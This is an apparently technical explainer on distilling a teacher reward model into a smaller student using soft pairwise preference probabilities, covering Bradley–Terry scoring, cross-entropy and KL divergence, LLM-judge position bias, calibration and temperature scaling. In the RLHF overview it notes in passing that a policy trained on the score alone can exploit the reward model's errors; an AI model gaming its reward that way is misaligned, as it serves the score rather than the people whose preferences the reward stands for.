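# Distilling a teacher reward model into a student through soft pairwise preference probabilities

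## Reward models, pairwise preferences and knowledge distillation

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for better responses. Developers of large language models use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model that already follows instructions learns to give the answers people prefer. Reward model distillation trains one reward model, the student, to copy the preferences of another model, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and takes less compute to run. In distillation through soft pairwise preferences, the teacher gives the probability that the first response in a pair is better, such as 0.73, whereas ordinary training data records only which response was preferred.

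*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF to language models, lays out the procedure in three steps. First, human labellers pick the better of two summaries of the same Reddit post. A reward model then learns to predict the log odds that a given summary is the better one. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model that writes the summaries, called the policy, to earn higher scores. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes this last step as a loop in which the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them and the algorithm updates the policy's weights, often for thousands or millions of batches. Most implementations also subtract a penalty when the policy moves away from its starting point, because a policy trained on the score alone can exploit the reward model's errors.

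Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a reason to collect comparisons instead of expert-written answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, they point out that tone, politeness or harmlessness rarely comes down to one correct response that a person could write for a model to imitate, but the same person can usually choose between two finished answers. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the South African president is and prefers one model's answer, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, to another's, which names Jacob Zuma.

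### The Bradley–Terry model

A comparison yields a winner and no score, so training needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength and says that an item wins with probability equal to its share of the two strengths, so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Reward models write the strength as e raised to the power of the score, which lets scores take any value, positive or negative. For two responses a and b to a prompt x, the probability that a wins is then

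p = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns a score difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and large positive differences into probabilities near 1. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this to chess ratings, where the difference in Elo points estimates the chance that one player beats the other.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a single score has no meaning by itself. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of language model training, reports scores from a public reward model on HH-RLHF, a well-known collection of human comparisons. The winning and losing responses both received negative scores, but the winners still scored higher on average. The size of the differences sets the probabilities and also determines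 how much weight the reward has relative to the penalty for leaving the starting policy.

To fit the scores, training looks for those that make the labellers' choices most probable. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(r(x,winner) − r(x,loser)),

with natural logarithms. This is the hard-label loss, since the label records only who won. Suppose a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 1.0. The score difference is 1, the model's preference probability is σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. Had the user preferred the Zuma answer, the loss would have been −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31. If training widens the gap from 1 to 3, the probability rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to about 0.05. It never reaches zero, so a hard label always rewards a wider gap, however close the user's decision was. Other pairs hold the scores back, and so does stopping early: Lambert gives a single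 pass over the data as the most common practice, to avoid overfitting.

A hard label also discards information about how strong the preference was. Lambert reports that some early RLHF projects asked labellers to mark their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly for one response to strongly for the other, then reduced the answers to a winner and a loser for training. Meta's Llama 2 team tried to keep the strength of preference by adding a loss term that required a larger score gap where labellers had expressed a stronger preference. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

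### Knowledge distillation

The idea of learning from another model's probabilities comes from work on classifiers. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had compressed an ensemble of models into one, and *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) built on that work and gave distillation its name. A trained classifier assigns a probability to every class, and the relative probabilities of the wrong classes are informative. For a picture of a BMW, it gives "garbage truck" very little probability, but far more than "carrot". Hinton and his co-authors proposed training a small model with the large model's probabilities as soft targets, either instead of the true labels or alongside them.

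Many of these probabilities are too small to affect training. Suppose a teacher assigns a handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7. The image evidently looks more like a 3 than a 7, but this difference would barely change the loss. A classifier computes a raw score z_i for each class i and converts the scores into probabilities proportional to e^(z_i/τ), where the temperature τ is normally 1. Raising τ flattens the distribution, which makes the small probabilities large enough to affect training. At τ = 20, and counting only those three digits, the probabilities for 2, 3 and 7 become roughly 0.54, 0.27 and 0.19. The student trains on these softened targets at the same temperature and returns to τ = 1 after training.

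On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when it learned from the true labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. This comparison somewhat favours distillation, because the 146-error network had no regularisation, while the teacher had plenty. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images, so it could learn what a 3 looks like only from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected a single bias term, although they tuned that correction on the test set.

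A preference pair has two outcomes and therefore only one wrong answer, so there is no pattern among wrong answers for the student to copy. A soft label can still show how close the decision was. Hinton and colleagues also argue that uncertain targets carry more information per example than hard ones and make the training gradient vary less from one example to the next, and this argument still applies when there are only two outcomes.

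### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Δ_T is the teacher's score difference on a pair of responses, and Δ_S is the student's. At a temperature of 1, the preference probabilities are p_T = σ(Δ_T) and p_S = σ(Δ_S). At temperature τ, they become σ(Δ_T/τ) and σ(Δ_S/τ). A teacher with Δ_T = 4 gives the first response a preference probability of 0.98 at τ = 1 and 0.73 at τ = 4.

The entropy of the teacher's probability measures how undecided the teacher is:

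H(p_T) = −p_T log p_T − (1 − p_T) log(1 − p_T).

It is zero when p_T is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, log 2 ≈ 0.69, at p_T = 0.5. Cross-entropy keeps the teacher's probabilities as weights and puts the student's inside the logarithms:

H(p_T, p_S) = −p_T log p_S − (1 − p_T) log(1 − p_S).

The gap between the two is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p_T ‖ p_S) = p_T log(p_T/p_S) + (1 − p_T) log((1 − p_T)/(1 − p_S)),

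which is zero when the student's probability equals the teacher's and positive otherwise. So cross-entropy is entropy plus KL divergence. With p_T = 0.73 and a student at p_S = 0.90, the cross-entropy is 0.70, of which 0.58 is the teacher's entropy and 0.12 the divergence. Training the student can remove only the 0.12. As Lambert notes for distillation in general, minimising cross-entropy against a fixed teacher is the same as minimising this divergence.

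Let y be the hard label, which is 1 if the first response was preferred and 0 if the second was. Its entropy is zero, and replacing p_T with y = 1 gives −log p_S, the hard-label loss. Ordinary reward model training is therefore cross-entropy with targets of 0 or 1.

### Soft pairwise targets before language models

This loss is older than RLHF and comes from web search. *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked et al., 2005) introduced RankNet, a neural network that scores each document a search engine returns for a query. It scores documents one at a time because evaluating pairs would have been too slow for many applications. It is trained on pairs of documents, each with a target probability that the first should rank above the second, and the loss is the cross-entropy between that target and the logistic function of the score difference. A student reward model minimises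 the same loss, with a prompt in place of the query and responses in place of the documents.

RankNet is a precedent for the formula but provides hardly any evidence for soft labels. Burges and colleagues suggested measuring target probabilities by asking several people about each pair. Their experiments used targets of 1 and 0, except for one on artificial data that also used 0.5 for ties. Training on the ties made little difference.

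A set of soft targets is consistent if a single set of scores can produce all of them. When each probability comes from the difference between two scores, those differences add up along a chain. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.6, then A must beat C with probability of about 0.69. If the target for A over C is 0.4 instead, a student that outputs scores can't fit all three targets exactly, however large it is. A teacher that is itself a reward model always produces consistent targets, but a language model that judges each pair separately may not.

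Later work kept the loss and varied the targets. *Deep Neural Network for Learning to Rank Query-Text Pairs* (2018) presents RankNet as a Bradley–Terry model with targets of 0, 0.5 or 1, and notes its use in Microsoft's Bing. *Rank-smoothed Pairwise Learning In Perceptual Quality Assessment* (2020) takes the probabilities from aggregated human comparisons, so its targets are soft. Search researchers also later distilled the rankers themselves, using a large ranker to teach a small, fast one. In RLHF, the 2017 work on human preferences already stored each judgement as a distribution over the two options, with all the probability on one option for a clear preference and an equal split for a tie. The format could also represent intermediate probabilities such as 0.73, but the human labels never included any.

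### Why distil a reward model

The main reason to distill a reward model is that a large one takes a lot of compute and memory to run. During policy training, the reward model must score every sampled response. In *Rufus-Air*, for example, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters generated all the rewards in the RLHF stage. A run with 100,000 prompts and 16 responses to each would need 1.6 million scores. Because the compute per score grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, a 70-billion-parameter reward model would need about nine times as much compute as an 8-billion one. It would also need memory alongside the policy and a frozen copy of the starting policy. PPO, the algorithm that early RLHF relied on, adds a value model, which estimates future reward.

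*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, used one reward model of 6 billion parameters for policies of every size. A reward model of 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable, and running it with an equally large value model would have greatly increased the computation. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion model led to equally strong policies. This weakens the case for distillation, because a small reward model that does as well when trained directly on human labels does not need a large teacher. However, this was one early system, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites scaling results in which larger reward models agree better with human preferences. Distillation tries to bring that better agreement to a smaller model that takes less computation to run.

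*Tiny Reward Models* (2025) treats the compute for a large reward model as a one-time requirement in RLHF but a recurring one in routing requests between models, filtering synthetic data and supervising a model's reasoning while it runs. That is fair for a developer who trains a policy once, but one who repeats RLHF for every new policy needs that compute each time. In either case, training the reward model is seldom the obstacle. According to *Beyond RLHF* (2025), it is usually enough to train a shallow network on top of an existing language model whose weights stay fixed. This reduces the compute needed for training, but every score still requires a pass through the whole language model.

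Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed for scoring. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter model to grade a sample of code files and trained a 0.5-billion-parameter student on the grades, which cut scoring compute roughly a hundredfold. The student had to preserve the teacher's ranking well enough for filtering, but did not have to reproduce the exact grades. The two 7-billion-parameter reward models in *Thinking with DistilQwen* (2025) also learned from very large teachers, but to score chains of reasoning. Both projects copied absolute scores, so they provide evidence about compute but little about learning from pairs.

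Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more in 2026, and one from a strong language model less than a cent. *RM-Distiller* (2026) starts from this difference in cost and treats general-purpose language models as teachers that can replace human annotators.

### Three uses of the word "distillation"

Distilling a language model commonly means training a student model to reproduce answers generated by a teacher model. This training doesn't use the probabilities the teacher assigned to alternatives.

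Copying the teacher's next-token distribution is closer to what Hinton and colleagues proposed. At each position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the student learns to match the whole distribution. This often requires the teacher and student to divide text into tokens in the same way.

In reward model distillation, the student learns to copy the teacher's preferences rather than its way of writing. For each pair of finished responses, the student receives the teacher's preference probability, p_T, and adjusts its scores until its own probability, p_S, is close to p_T. The two models can have different vocabularies and architectures because the student needs only this probability from the teacher.

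The student need not be a separate scorer, though. *Beyond RLHF* works with an equivalence under which any language model doubles as a reward model: the score of response a is γ log π(a|x), where π(a|x) is the probability that the language model gives to the response and γ is a positive scale factor, plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. In a score difference the constant cancels, leaving

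Δ_S = γ (log π(a|x) − log π(b|x)),

and the cross-entropy loss applies as before. Training then changes the policy itself, and no separate reward model has to score its responses.

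## How the teacher's preference probabilities are obtained

A soft label for a preference pair is a number between 0 and 1. It can come from a reward model's scores, from the answer probabilities of an LLM judge (a language model prompted to say which of two responses is better), or from a count of votes. The choice of method matters because the student learns any errors in the label.

### Score differences from a reward model

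A teacher that is a reward model scores the two responses separately, and the score difference Δ_T gives the preference probability p_T = σ(Δ_T/τ). With scores of 2.3 and 0.8, Δ_T is 1.5, and p_T is 0.82 at τ = 1 or 0.68 at τ = 2.

Swapping the responses changes Δ_T to −Δ_T and p_T to 1 − p_T, so the order of presentation has no effect. The method also takes little compute when a prompt has many responses, because scoring sixteen responses once each is enough to compute probabilities for all 120 pairs.

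The scale of the scores affects the probabilities. Doubling all of a teacher's scores would leave its ranking of every pair unchanged but raise the probability of 0.82 to 0.95. Two reward models that agree on every winner can therefore produce quite different soft labels.

### Answer probabilities from an LLM judge

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) obtain a preference probability from an LLM judge's next-token probabilities rather than from a score for each response. Their prompt starts with instructions and sometimes a few worked examples, then presents the text and the two candidate responses, and ends with words such as "Preferred Response=". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. They keep only the probabilities of "1" and "2" and divide each by their sum. For example, if these are 0.54 and 0.18, dividing by 0.72 gives a preference probability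 of 0.75 for the first response and 0.25 for the second.

The same result follows from the log-probabilities:

p_T = σ(log P("1") − log P("2")).

The difference inside the brackets, here about 1.10, is the log-odds of the first response, log(p_T/(1 − p_T)). It replaces Δ_T, and one can divide it by τ in the same way. However, the judge produces it for the pair as a whole, so labels for different pairs may be inconsistent with each other.

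Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on the teacher's two preference probabilities with the cross-entropy loss, which they note can be seen as a form of distillation. They used the probabilities because these carry more information than rounding them to a winner and a loser, or taking the preferred response from a written answer.

The order of the responses can change the judge's answer. To measure this, Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries to Google's PaLM 2 models twice, in opposite orders, and counted how often the model chose the same position both times. The large model did so in 18% of pairs, the small one in 21% and the extra-small one in 56%, slightly more than the 50% expected from a judge that picks at random. When the large model chose the same position twice, it chose the first in 94% of cases, whereas the small and extra-small models chose the second in 91% and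 99%.

These models are from 2023, but *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in two newer open models using the same kind of test. When probabilities were taken from the answer tokens, the verdict stayed the same after a swap in 80% of pairs for Gemma-2-9B and only 65% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

The usual remedy for position bias is to query the judge in both orders and average the results. If the judge gives a response a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the average is 0.75, which is the value Lee and colleagues would use. Averaging the log-odds instead gives (2.20 + 0.41)/2 ≈ 1.30, or a probability of about 0.79.

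Which average is better depends on how the bias works. If coming first adds a fixed amount b to a response's log-odds and coming second subtracts b, averaging the log-odds cancels b exactly, while averaging the probabilities gives a result too close to 0.5. But the bias may not take this form, and averaging the probabilities prevents one extreme answer from dominating the result. For example, if the two orders give 0.999 and 0.4, averaging the probabilities gives 0.70, while averaging the log-odds gives 0.96.

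Neither average can recover a preference if the judge's output depends only on the order of the responses. For example, a judge that gives 0.95 to whichever response comes first produces an averaged label of 0.5 for every pair. The student would then learn that the two responses are equally good, although the judge has not compared their quality.

### Vote shares

A vote share is the fraction of judgements that favour the first response. The judgements can come from one LLM judge asked repeatedly, several reward models or several people.

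When the judge compares the same pair repeatedly, it writes new reasoning each time and may reach a different verdict. The soft label is the share of verdicts for the first response, so seven out of ten give 0.7. This method works even when a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, but ten verdicts give only a rough estimate. If the judge would choose the first response 70% of the time in the long run, the standard error of the share from ten verdicts is about 0.14. At a long-run rate of 90%, all ten verdicts agree about a third of the time, which gives a hard label of 1.

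The preference probability can also be the fraction of several reward models that score the first response higher, but this ignores the size of their score differences. It is better to convert each model's score difference into a probability and average the probabilities. For example, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 average to 0.67. Averaging the raw scores would give the most influence to the model with the widest scale.

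*Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022) kept the same judge but varied the question it was asked. The researchers wrote 16 principles for choosing the less harmful response and drew one at random for each comparison. Each pair was therefore judged under only one principle, and the reward model averaged over the principles by training on the whole dataset. The researchers found that this made the reward model's behaviour notably more robust than using one principle throughout.

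Votes from people have the clearest meaning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treat the true preference probability as the share of the whole population that would choose the first response, and one annotator's label as a random draw from that population. They also allow for carelessness. If an annotator pays attention to a fraction η of the pairs and guesses on the rest, the chance of a vote for the first response is

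ηp + (1 − η)/2,

where p is the true share. With p = 0.9 and η = 0.8, this comes to 0.82. Adding more annotators of the same kind makes the estimate more precise, but it settles on 0.82 and not on 0.9.

Few preference datasets have enough annotators per pair to estimate preference probabilities from their votes, so Li and colleagues used a language model to simulate annotators. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each pair ten times, with a randomly chosen persona in each prompt. The resulting vote shares depend on the personas they wrote and how Gemini simulates them, so they may not resemble the disagreements among real users.

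### Calibration

A teacher's probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. For example, among all pairs where the teacher gives the first response a 0.7 probability of winning, that response should win 70% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) derives this definition as the two-item case of a general definition for rankings.

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the pairs into bins by predicted probability, takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of pairs. Suppose a teacher gives the first response a 0.9 probability of winning on each of 100 pairs, and the first response wins 80 of them. On another 100 pairs, the teacher gives it a probability of 0.6, and it wins 60. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05.

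Preference datasets often list the winner first, which makes the first response's observed win rate 1 in every bin. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) explains that only a teacher that is certain and right about every pair can then reach zero calibration error. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by entering every pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels.

A teacher can have a low ECE and still be uninformative. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model can reach an ECE of zero by always predicting the dataset's average label. When every pair appears in both orders, that average is 0.5, so a teacher that always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but gives the student no information about which response is better. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the label, penalises this teacher with a score of 0.25, compared with 0 for a teacher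 that is always right with full confidence.

Training on hard labels can make reward models overconfident. The loss always rewards a wider score gap, so training can widen the gaps on familiar pairs more than the model's accuracy on new pairs justifies. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found that reward models trained on noisier labels had lower calibration error, which fits this explanation because wrong labels penalise large gaps and so limit them. *Constitutional AI* also warns, based on earlier work by the same team, that reward model scores become less calibrated at high values.

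A reward model can rank responses well and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. *Calibrated Preference Learning* tested models from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark in which each model scores four responses to a prompt, and converted the scores into probabilities that each response was the best. The best-calibrated models tended to be accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. Calibration tracked performance most closely on safety and on spotting off-topic answers, and least closely on mathematics and on following precise instructions, where a small slip can make a whole answer wrong. Because the test compared four responses rather than two, it is only indirect evidence about soft pairwise labels.

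Even when differences between the teacher's scores are calibrated, a single score is not a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step before using a single score as a probability, for example to decide whether a response is safe to send. Distillation from pairs doesn't need that step because it uses only the differences between scores.

For an LLM judge, the probability of the token "1" comes from training to predict text and follow instructions. That training doesn't tie the probability to the share of people who would choose the first response, though the two may still be close. *Constitutional AI* expected good calibration from multiple-choice answers and found its judge "reasonably well-calibrated" on comparisons that tested for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Li and colleagues found an expected calibration error of 0.13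 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.21 for Qwen-2.5-7B, which is large for probabilities used as training targets. The two findings are hard to compare because *Constitutional AI* mostly used a model without instruction training, and Li and colleagues measured calibration against Gemini's votes.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Asking a judge model to reason before it answers often improves its choices. On summaries, Lee and colleagues raised the large PaLM 2 model's agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 77.5% by adding a request for reasoning to their basic prompt. But reasoning also makes the probability less useful as a measure of preference, because it usually ends by naming the better response. The final token then only repeats that name, so its probability reflects the choice already written and is close to 0 or 1.

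Suppose a judge's reasoning favors the first response in 70% of attempts and the second in 30%, and the judge then assigns a probability of 0.99 to whichever response its reasoning favored. A single attempt gives the first response a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01. Only the average over many attempts, 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.70, reflects the 70/30 split.

Averaging over several attempts has given disappointing results. When Lee and colleagues averaged over 16 sampled pieces of reasoning, agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% to between 76.2% and 72.8%, and it fell furthest when the sampling was most random. They suspect that random sampling produces worse reasoning. Agreement depends only on which side of 0.5 a label falls, so the averaged labels could still have been better calibrated. Li and colleagues measured calibration for Gemma-2-9B and found an expected calibration error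 (ECE) of 0.137 for the share of 30 votes, against 0.129 for the answer-token probabilities without reasoning. Increasing the votes from 10 to 30 had lowered the ECE by only 0.002. More votes reduce random error, so most of the error here was evidently systematic.

*Constitutional AI* used a cruder method. When the teacher answered without reasoning first, the paper normalised the log-probabilities of the answers "(A)" and "(B)" and used them directly as soft labels, which gave much better results than hard labels. When the teacher reasoned first, the paper clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest end of that range. Clamping to 20–80% improved the results slightly and 40–60% improved them further, so the paper used 40–60% for its main results. Without clamping, the trained policies learned to give more extreme responses. The paper reports all of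 these comparisons only qualitatively.

Clamping the probabilities to 40–60% turns 0.99 into 0.60, which reduces the student's target score difference from 4.6 to 0.41. Since nearly all the original probabilities were close to 0 or 1, nearly all the labels became 0.4 or 0.6. These labels still recorded only the winner, because clamping can't restore the difference between a close decision and an easy one. Clamping limits overconfidence but doesn't calibrate the probabilities, since nobody had checked whether the verdicts were right 60% of the time.

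### Fitting the temperature and binning

Human labels that the teacher did not train on can be used to correct its probabilities. Temperature scaling chooses the single value of τ that minimises the average cross-entropy between these labels and σ(Δ_T/τ). Suppose a teacher gives its preferred response a probability of 0.9 on many pairs but is right on only 75% of them. The log-odds of 0.9 are 2.20 and those of 0.75 are 1.10, so τ = 2 corrects these pairs. The same τ turns 0.6 into 0.55. A fitted τ above 1 means the teacher was overconfident, and a τ below 1 means it was underconfident.

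Calibrating the labels requires dividing only the teacher's score difference by τ and leaving the student at a temperature of 1. Hinton and colleagues instead applied their temperature to both the teacher and the student. Doing so here would make the loss lowest when Δ_S equals the original Δ_T, leaving the student as overconfident as the teacher.

Temperature scaling never changes which response the teacher prefers, so it can't correct a wrong preference. It also applies the same factor, τ, to every pair. A teacher may be overconfident about mathematics and underconfident about tone, and no single τ can correct both.

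Histogram binning makes no assumption about the shape of the error. It sorts the labelled pairs into bins by the teacher's probability and replaces every probability in a bin with the frequency observed there. If the first response wins 78% of the pairs between 0.9 and 1.0, then every new pair in that range gets 0.78. Binning needs many more labelled pairs than fitting one number. With 100 pairs in a bin, the standard error of that 0.78 is about 0.04. Binning also gives pairs at 0.91 and 0.99 the same probability, which discards some of the teacher's information.

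Binning can also hurt distillation by making a reward model's labels inconsistent, which division by τ never does. If A scores 1 higher than B, and B scores 1 higher than C, then A scores 2 higher than C. The probabilities for A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88. If binning changes them to 0.70, 0.70 and 0.75, a student that matched the first two would have to give 0.84 for the third, rather than 0.75.

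Liu and colleagues estimated the true preference probabilities in four comparison datasets, using either probabilities recorded in the data or those of an open reward model after calibration. Most pairs in the PKU safety dataset had probabilities near 0.5, while most in the Skywork dataset had a clear winner. Soft labels can add more information to the PKU dataset, because hard labels would record its near-ties as wins. But the estimates assume that a calibrated reward model is a fair substitute for the population, which calibration alone can't establish.

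### Training the judge to give better probabilities

Li and colleagues went further and trained the judge itself. Their judges write the probability out as a number, with or without reasoning before it, so the answer token no longer has to serve as a measure of confidence. They compared two ways of spending about 50,000 labels. One was supervised training on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, in which the judge learned to write the vote share. The other was reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one vote each. If y is that vote and p is the number the judge writes, the reward is

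1 − (p − y)².

This reward trains the judge to give probabilities between 0 and 1, even though each vote is either 0 or 1. If the true share of votes equal to 1 is q and the judge gives probability p, the expected reward is 1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(q − p), so the expected reward is highest at p = q. For example, when q is 0.7, the expected reward is 0.79 at p = 0.7 and 0.70 at p = 1.

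The table compares these judges with the simpler methods on 1,000 test pairs, and lower is better in every column. The squared error is the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the share of ten Gemini votes. It is more relevant to distillation than the ECE, because the student is trained to match each pair's label, not a bin's average.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B, ECE | Gemma-2-9B, squared error | Qwen-2.5-7B, ECE | Qwen-2.5-7B, squared error |
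|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probabilities | 0.129 | 0.116 | 0.210 | 0.178 |
| Share of 30 votes | 0.137 | 0.122 | 0.208 | 0.184 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.153 | 0.117 |
| Supervised training on vote shares | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.134 | 0.114 |
| Reinforcement learning on single votes | 0.088 | 0.076 | 0.102 | 0.089 |

In Li and colleagues' own results on Gemma-2-9B, temperature scaling has a lower ECE than any of the trained judges and a lower squared error than the supervised one. This contradicts their claim that their training beats the other methods on every measure. Temperature scaling fits only one number, which takes so much less compute than training a judge that it should be the first thing to try.

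Reinforcement learning is clearly better at choosing the right response. It raised agreement with the majority of Gemini's votes from 81% to 87% for Gemma-2-9B and from 74% to 86% for Qwen-2.5-7B, while temperature scaling left agreement almost unchanged. It also reduced position bias, so that both models kept the same verdict in about 90% of pairs when the order of the responses was swapped. Li and colleagues attribute its lead over supervised training to the greater variety of pairs. They may be right, but the training method changed along with the data, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

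Gemini supplied the votes for both training and testing, so all these figures measure how closely the judges match Gemini's simulated annotators. The only test against human judgments used PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 pairs with three human annotators each. The Gemma judge trained by reinforcement learning agreed with the majority on 73% of pairs, compared with 66% reported earlier for GPT-4. That test scored only the judge's choices. Testing whether its probabilities also match how people split would require many more than three annotators per pair.

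## The cross-entropy loss on soft labels

Once every pair has a soft label, training adjusts the student's scores until its own preference probabilities come close to the teacher's. The loss for one pair is

L = −[p_T log p_S + (1 − p_T) log(1 − p_S)],

where p_S = σ(Δ_S) and p_T stays fixed. Lee and colleagues compute p_S as a softmax over the student's two scores, which gives the same number. Swapping the responses leaves the loss unchanged, so the dataset needs each pair in only one order.

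### The minimum is the teacher's entropy

Cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus the teacher's entropy, so the loss is

L = D(p_T ‖ p_S) + H(p_T).

The student can reduce only D, so the smallest possible loss on a soft label is H(p_T), which is greater than zero. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) gives the same identity for soft labels made by averaging several human raters.

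The raw loss is a poor guide to how well the student has learned, because its lowest possible value is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities. Suppose one teacher gives every pair a probability of 0.73 and another gives every pair 0.95. The lowest possible losses are 0.58 and 0.20. A student with a loss of 0.59 under the first teacher is almost a perfect copy, while a student with a loss of 0.25 under the second still has a divergence of 0.05 from its teacher. Subtracting the entropy from the loss before plotting it leaves only the divergence.

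### The gradient

The derivative of log σ(Δ) is 1 − σ(Δ), and the derivative of log(1 − σ(Δ)) is −σ(Δ). Hence

dL/dΔ_S = −p_T(1 − p_S) + (1 − p_T)p_S = p_S − p_T.

A gradient descent step on the score difference, with step size η, replaces Δ_S with Δ_S − η(p_S − p_T). This raises Δ_S when the student's preference probability is below the teacher's and lowers it when the student's is above. The second derivative, p_S(1 − p_S), is always positive, so the loss has a single minimum in Δ_S, at Δ_S = Δ_T, though it can still have many minima in the weights of a neural network.

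If a teacher scores two responses 2 and 1, then Δ_T = 1 and p_T ≈ 0.731. The table shows the loss and gradient as the student's score difference grows, first with this soft label and then with a hard label that records only that the first response won.

| Δ_S | Soft-label loss | Soft-label gradient | Hard-label loss | Hard-label gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | −0.231 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
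| 1 | 0.582 | 0 | 0.313 | −0.269 |
| 3 | 0.855 | 0.222 | 0.049 | −0.047 |
| 5 | 1.351 | 0.262 | 0.007 | −0.007 |

The gradient under the soft label is zero at a score difference of 1, and training reduces any larger difference. Under the hard label, the gradient is still −0.269 at a difference of 1 and stays negative however far apart the scores move, so training keeps increasing the difference.

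The gradient for a single pair always lies between −1 and 1, so one badly wrong pair can't dominate a batch. The loss itself has no upper limit, because it grows roughly in proportion to Δ_S when the student is confidently wrong. The KL divergence can likewise be infinite, so *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves its results for a truncated version.

A soft label of 0.5 also affects the student. If the student has Δ_S = 2 on such a pair, the gradient is 0.38, and training pulls the two scores together. This is correct if the responses are equally good. But *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) points out that human raters can also split evenly when one response has a serious flaw that few of them notice, for example when it is fluent but subtly misleading. A label of 0.5 from an LLM judge is ambiguous in the same way, because the judge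 may miss the flaw too. The loss is the same in both cases, so the student is trained to score the flawed response as highly as the other one.

### Unbounded scores under hard labels

A dataset with hard labels is separable if some setting of the student's weights scores every winner above its loser. Doubling all the scores then widens every gap and lowers the loss on every pair. Repeated doubling brings the total loss closer to zero but never to zero, so no finite set of scores minimises it. The scores keep growing until something outside the loss stops them, such as weight decay or ending training early.

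If seven of ten annotators prefer the first response and the dataset keeps all ten votes, the average hard-label loss equals the soft-label loss with p_T = 0.7, which is minimized when the student's reward difference is log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Large preference datasets usually hold one vote per pair, so a flexible model rarely has to fit conflicting labels for the same pair.

A teacher can produce hard labels in two ways. Always choosing the response the teacher prefers causes the unbounded problem described above. Drawing the label at random, so that the first response wins with probability p_T, gives a loss with the right minimum on average but adds noise. At Δ_S = 0 and p_T = 0.731, the gradient is −0.5 in 73.1% of draws and +0.5 in the rest, which averages to −0.231, exactly the soft-label gradient. *Beyond RLHF*, where the student is a language model interpreted as a reward model, derives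 the soft-label loss this way. Because p_T is known, one can compute the average over possible labels directly, without sampling noise.

The method in *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) limits the growth of scores without a teacher. After each pass over the data, it updates the labels using the reward model's own predicted probabilities, to keep the model from overfitting to pairs it has seldom seen. If the model gives a winner a probability of 0.73 and the update moves the label halfway from 1 to that value, the new label is 0.865 and the gradient shrinks from −0.27 to −0.135. These labels contain only what the model has already learned from the same data, whereas a teacher can add information.

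Soft labels give the student a finite target score difference for every pair, but it can be large. A probability of 0.999 corresponds to a score difference of 6.9, and as the student's score difference grows toward that value, the gradient is almost the same as with a hard label for most of the way. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, every probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1, so a teacher's score difference of more than about 6.2 becomes a hard label. Storing Δ_T instead of p_T and computing the probability in 32-bit precision prevents this.

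### What the loss leaves undetermined

Suppose the teacher scores three responses to a prompt 2, 1 and 0, and the student scores them 7, 6 and 5. The differences between scores are the same, so the loss on each pair is the lowest possible, just as it would be if the student had also given 2, 1 and 0. Training therefore determines the student's scores for a prompt only up to an additive constant, which can differ between prompts.

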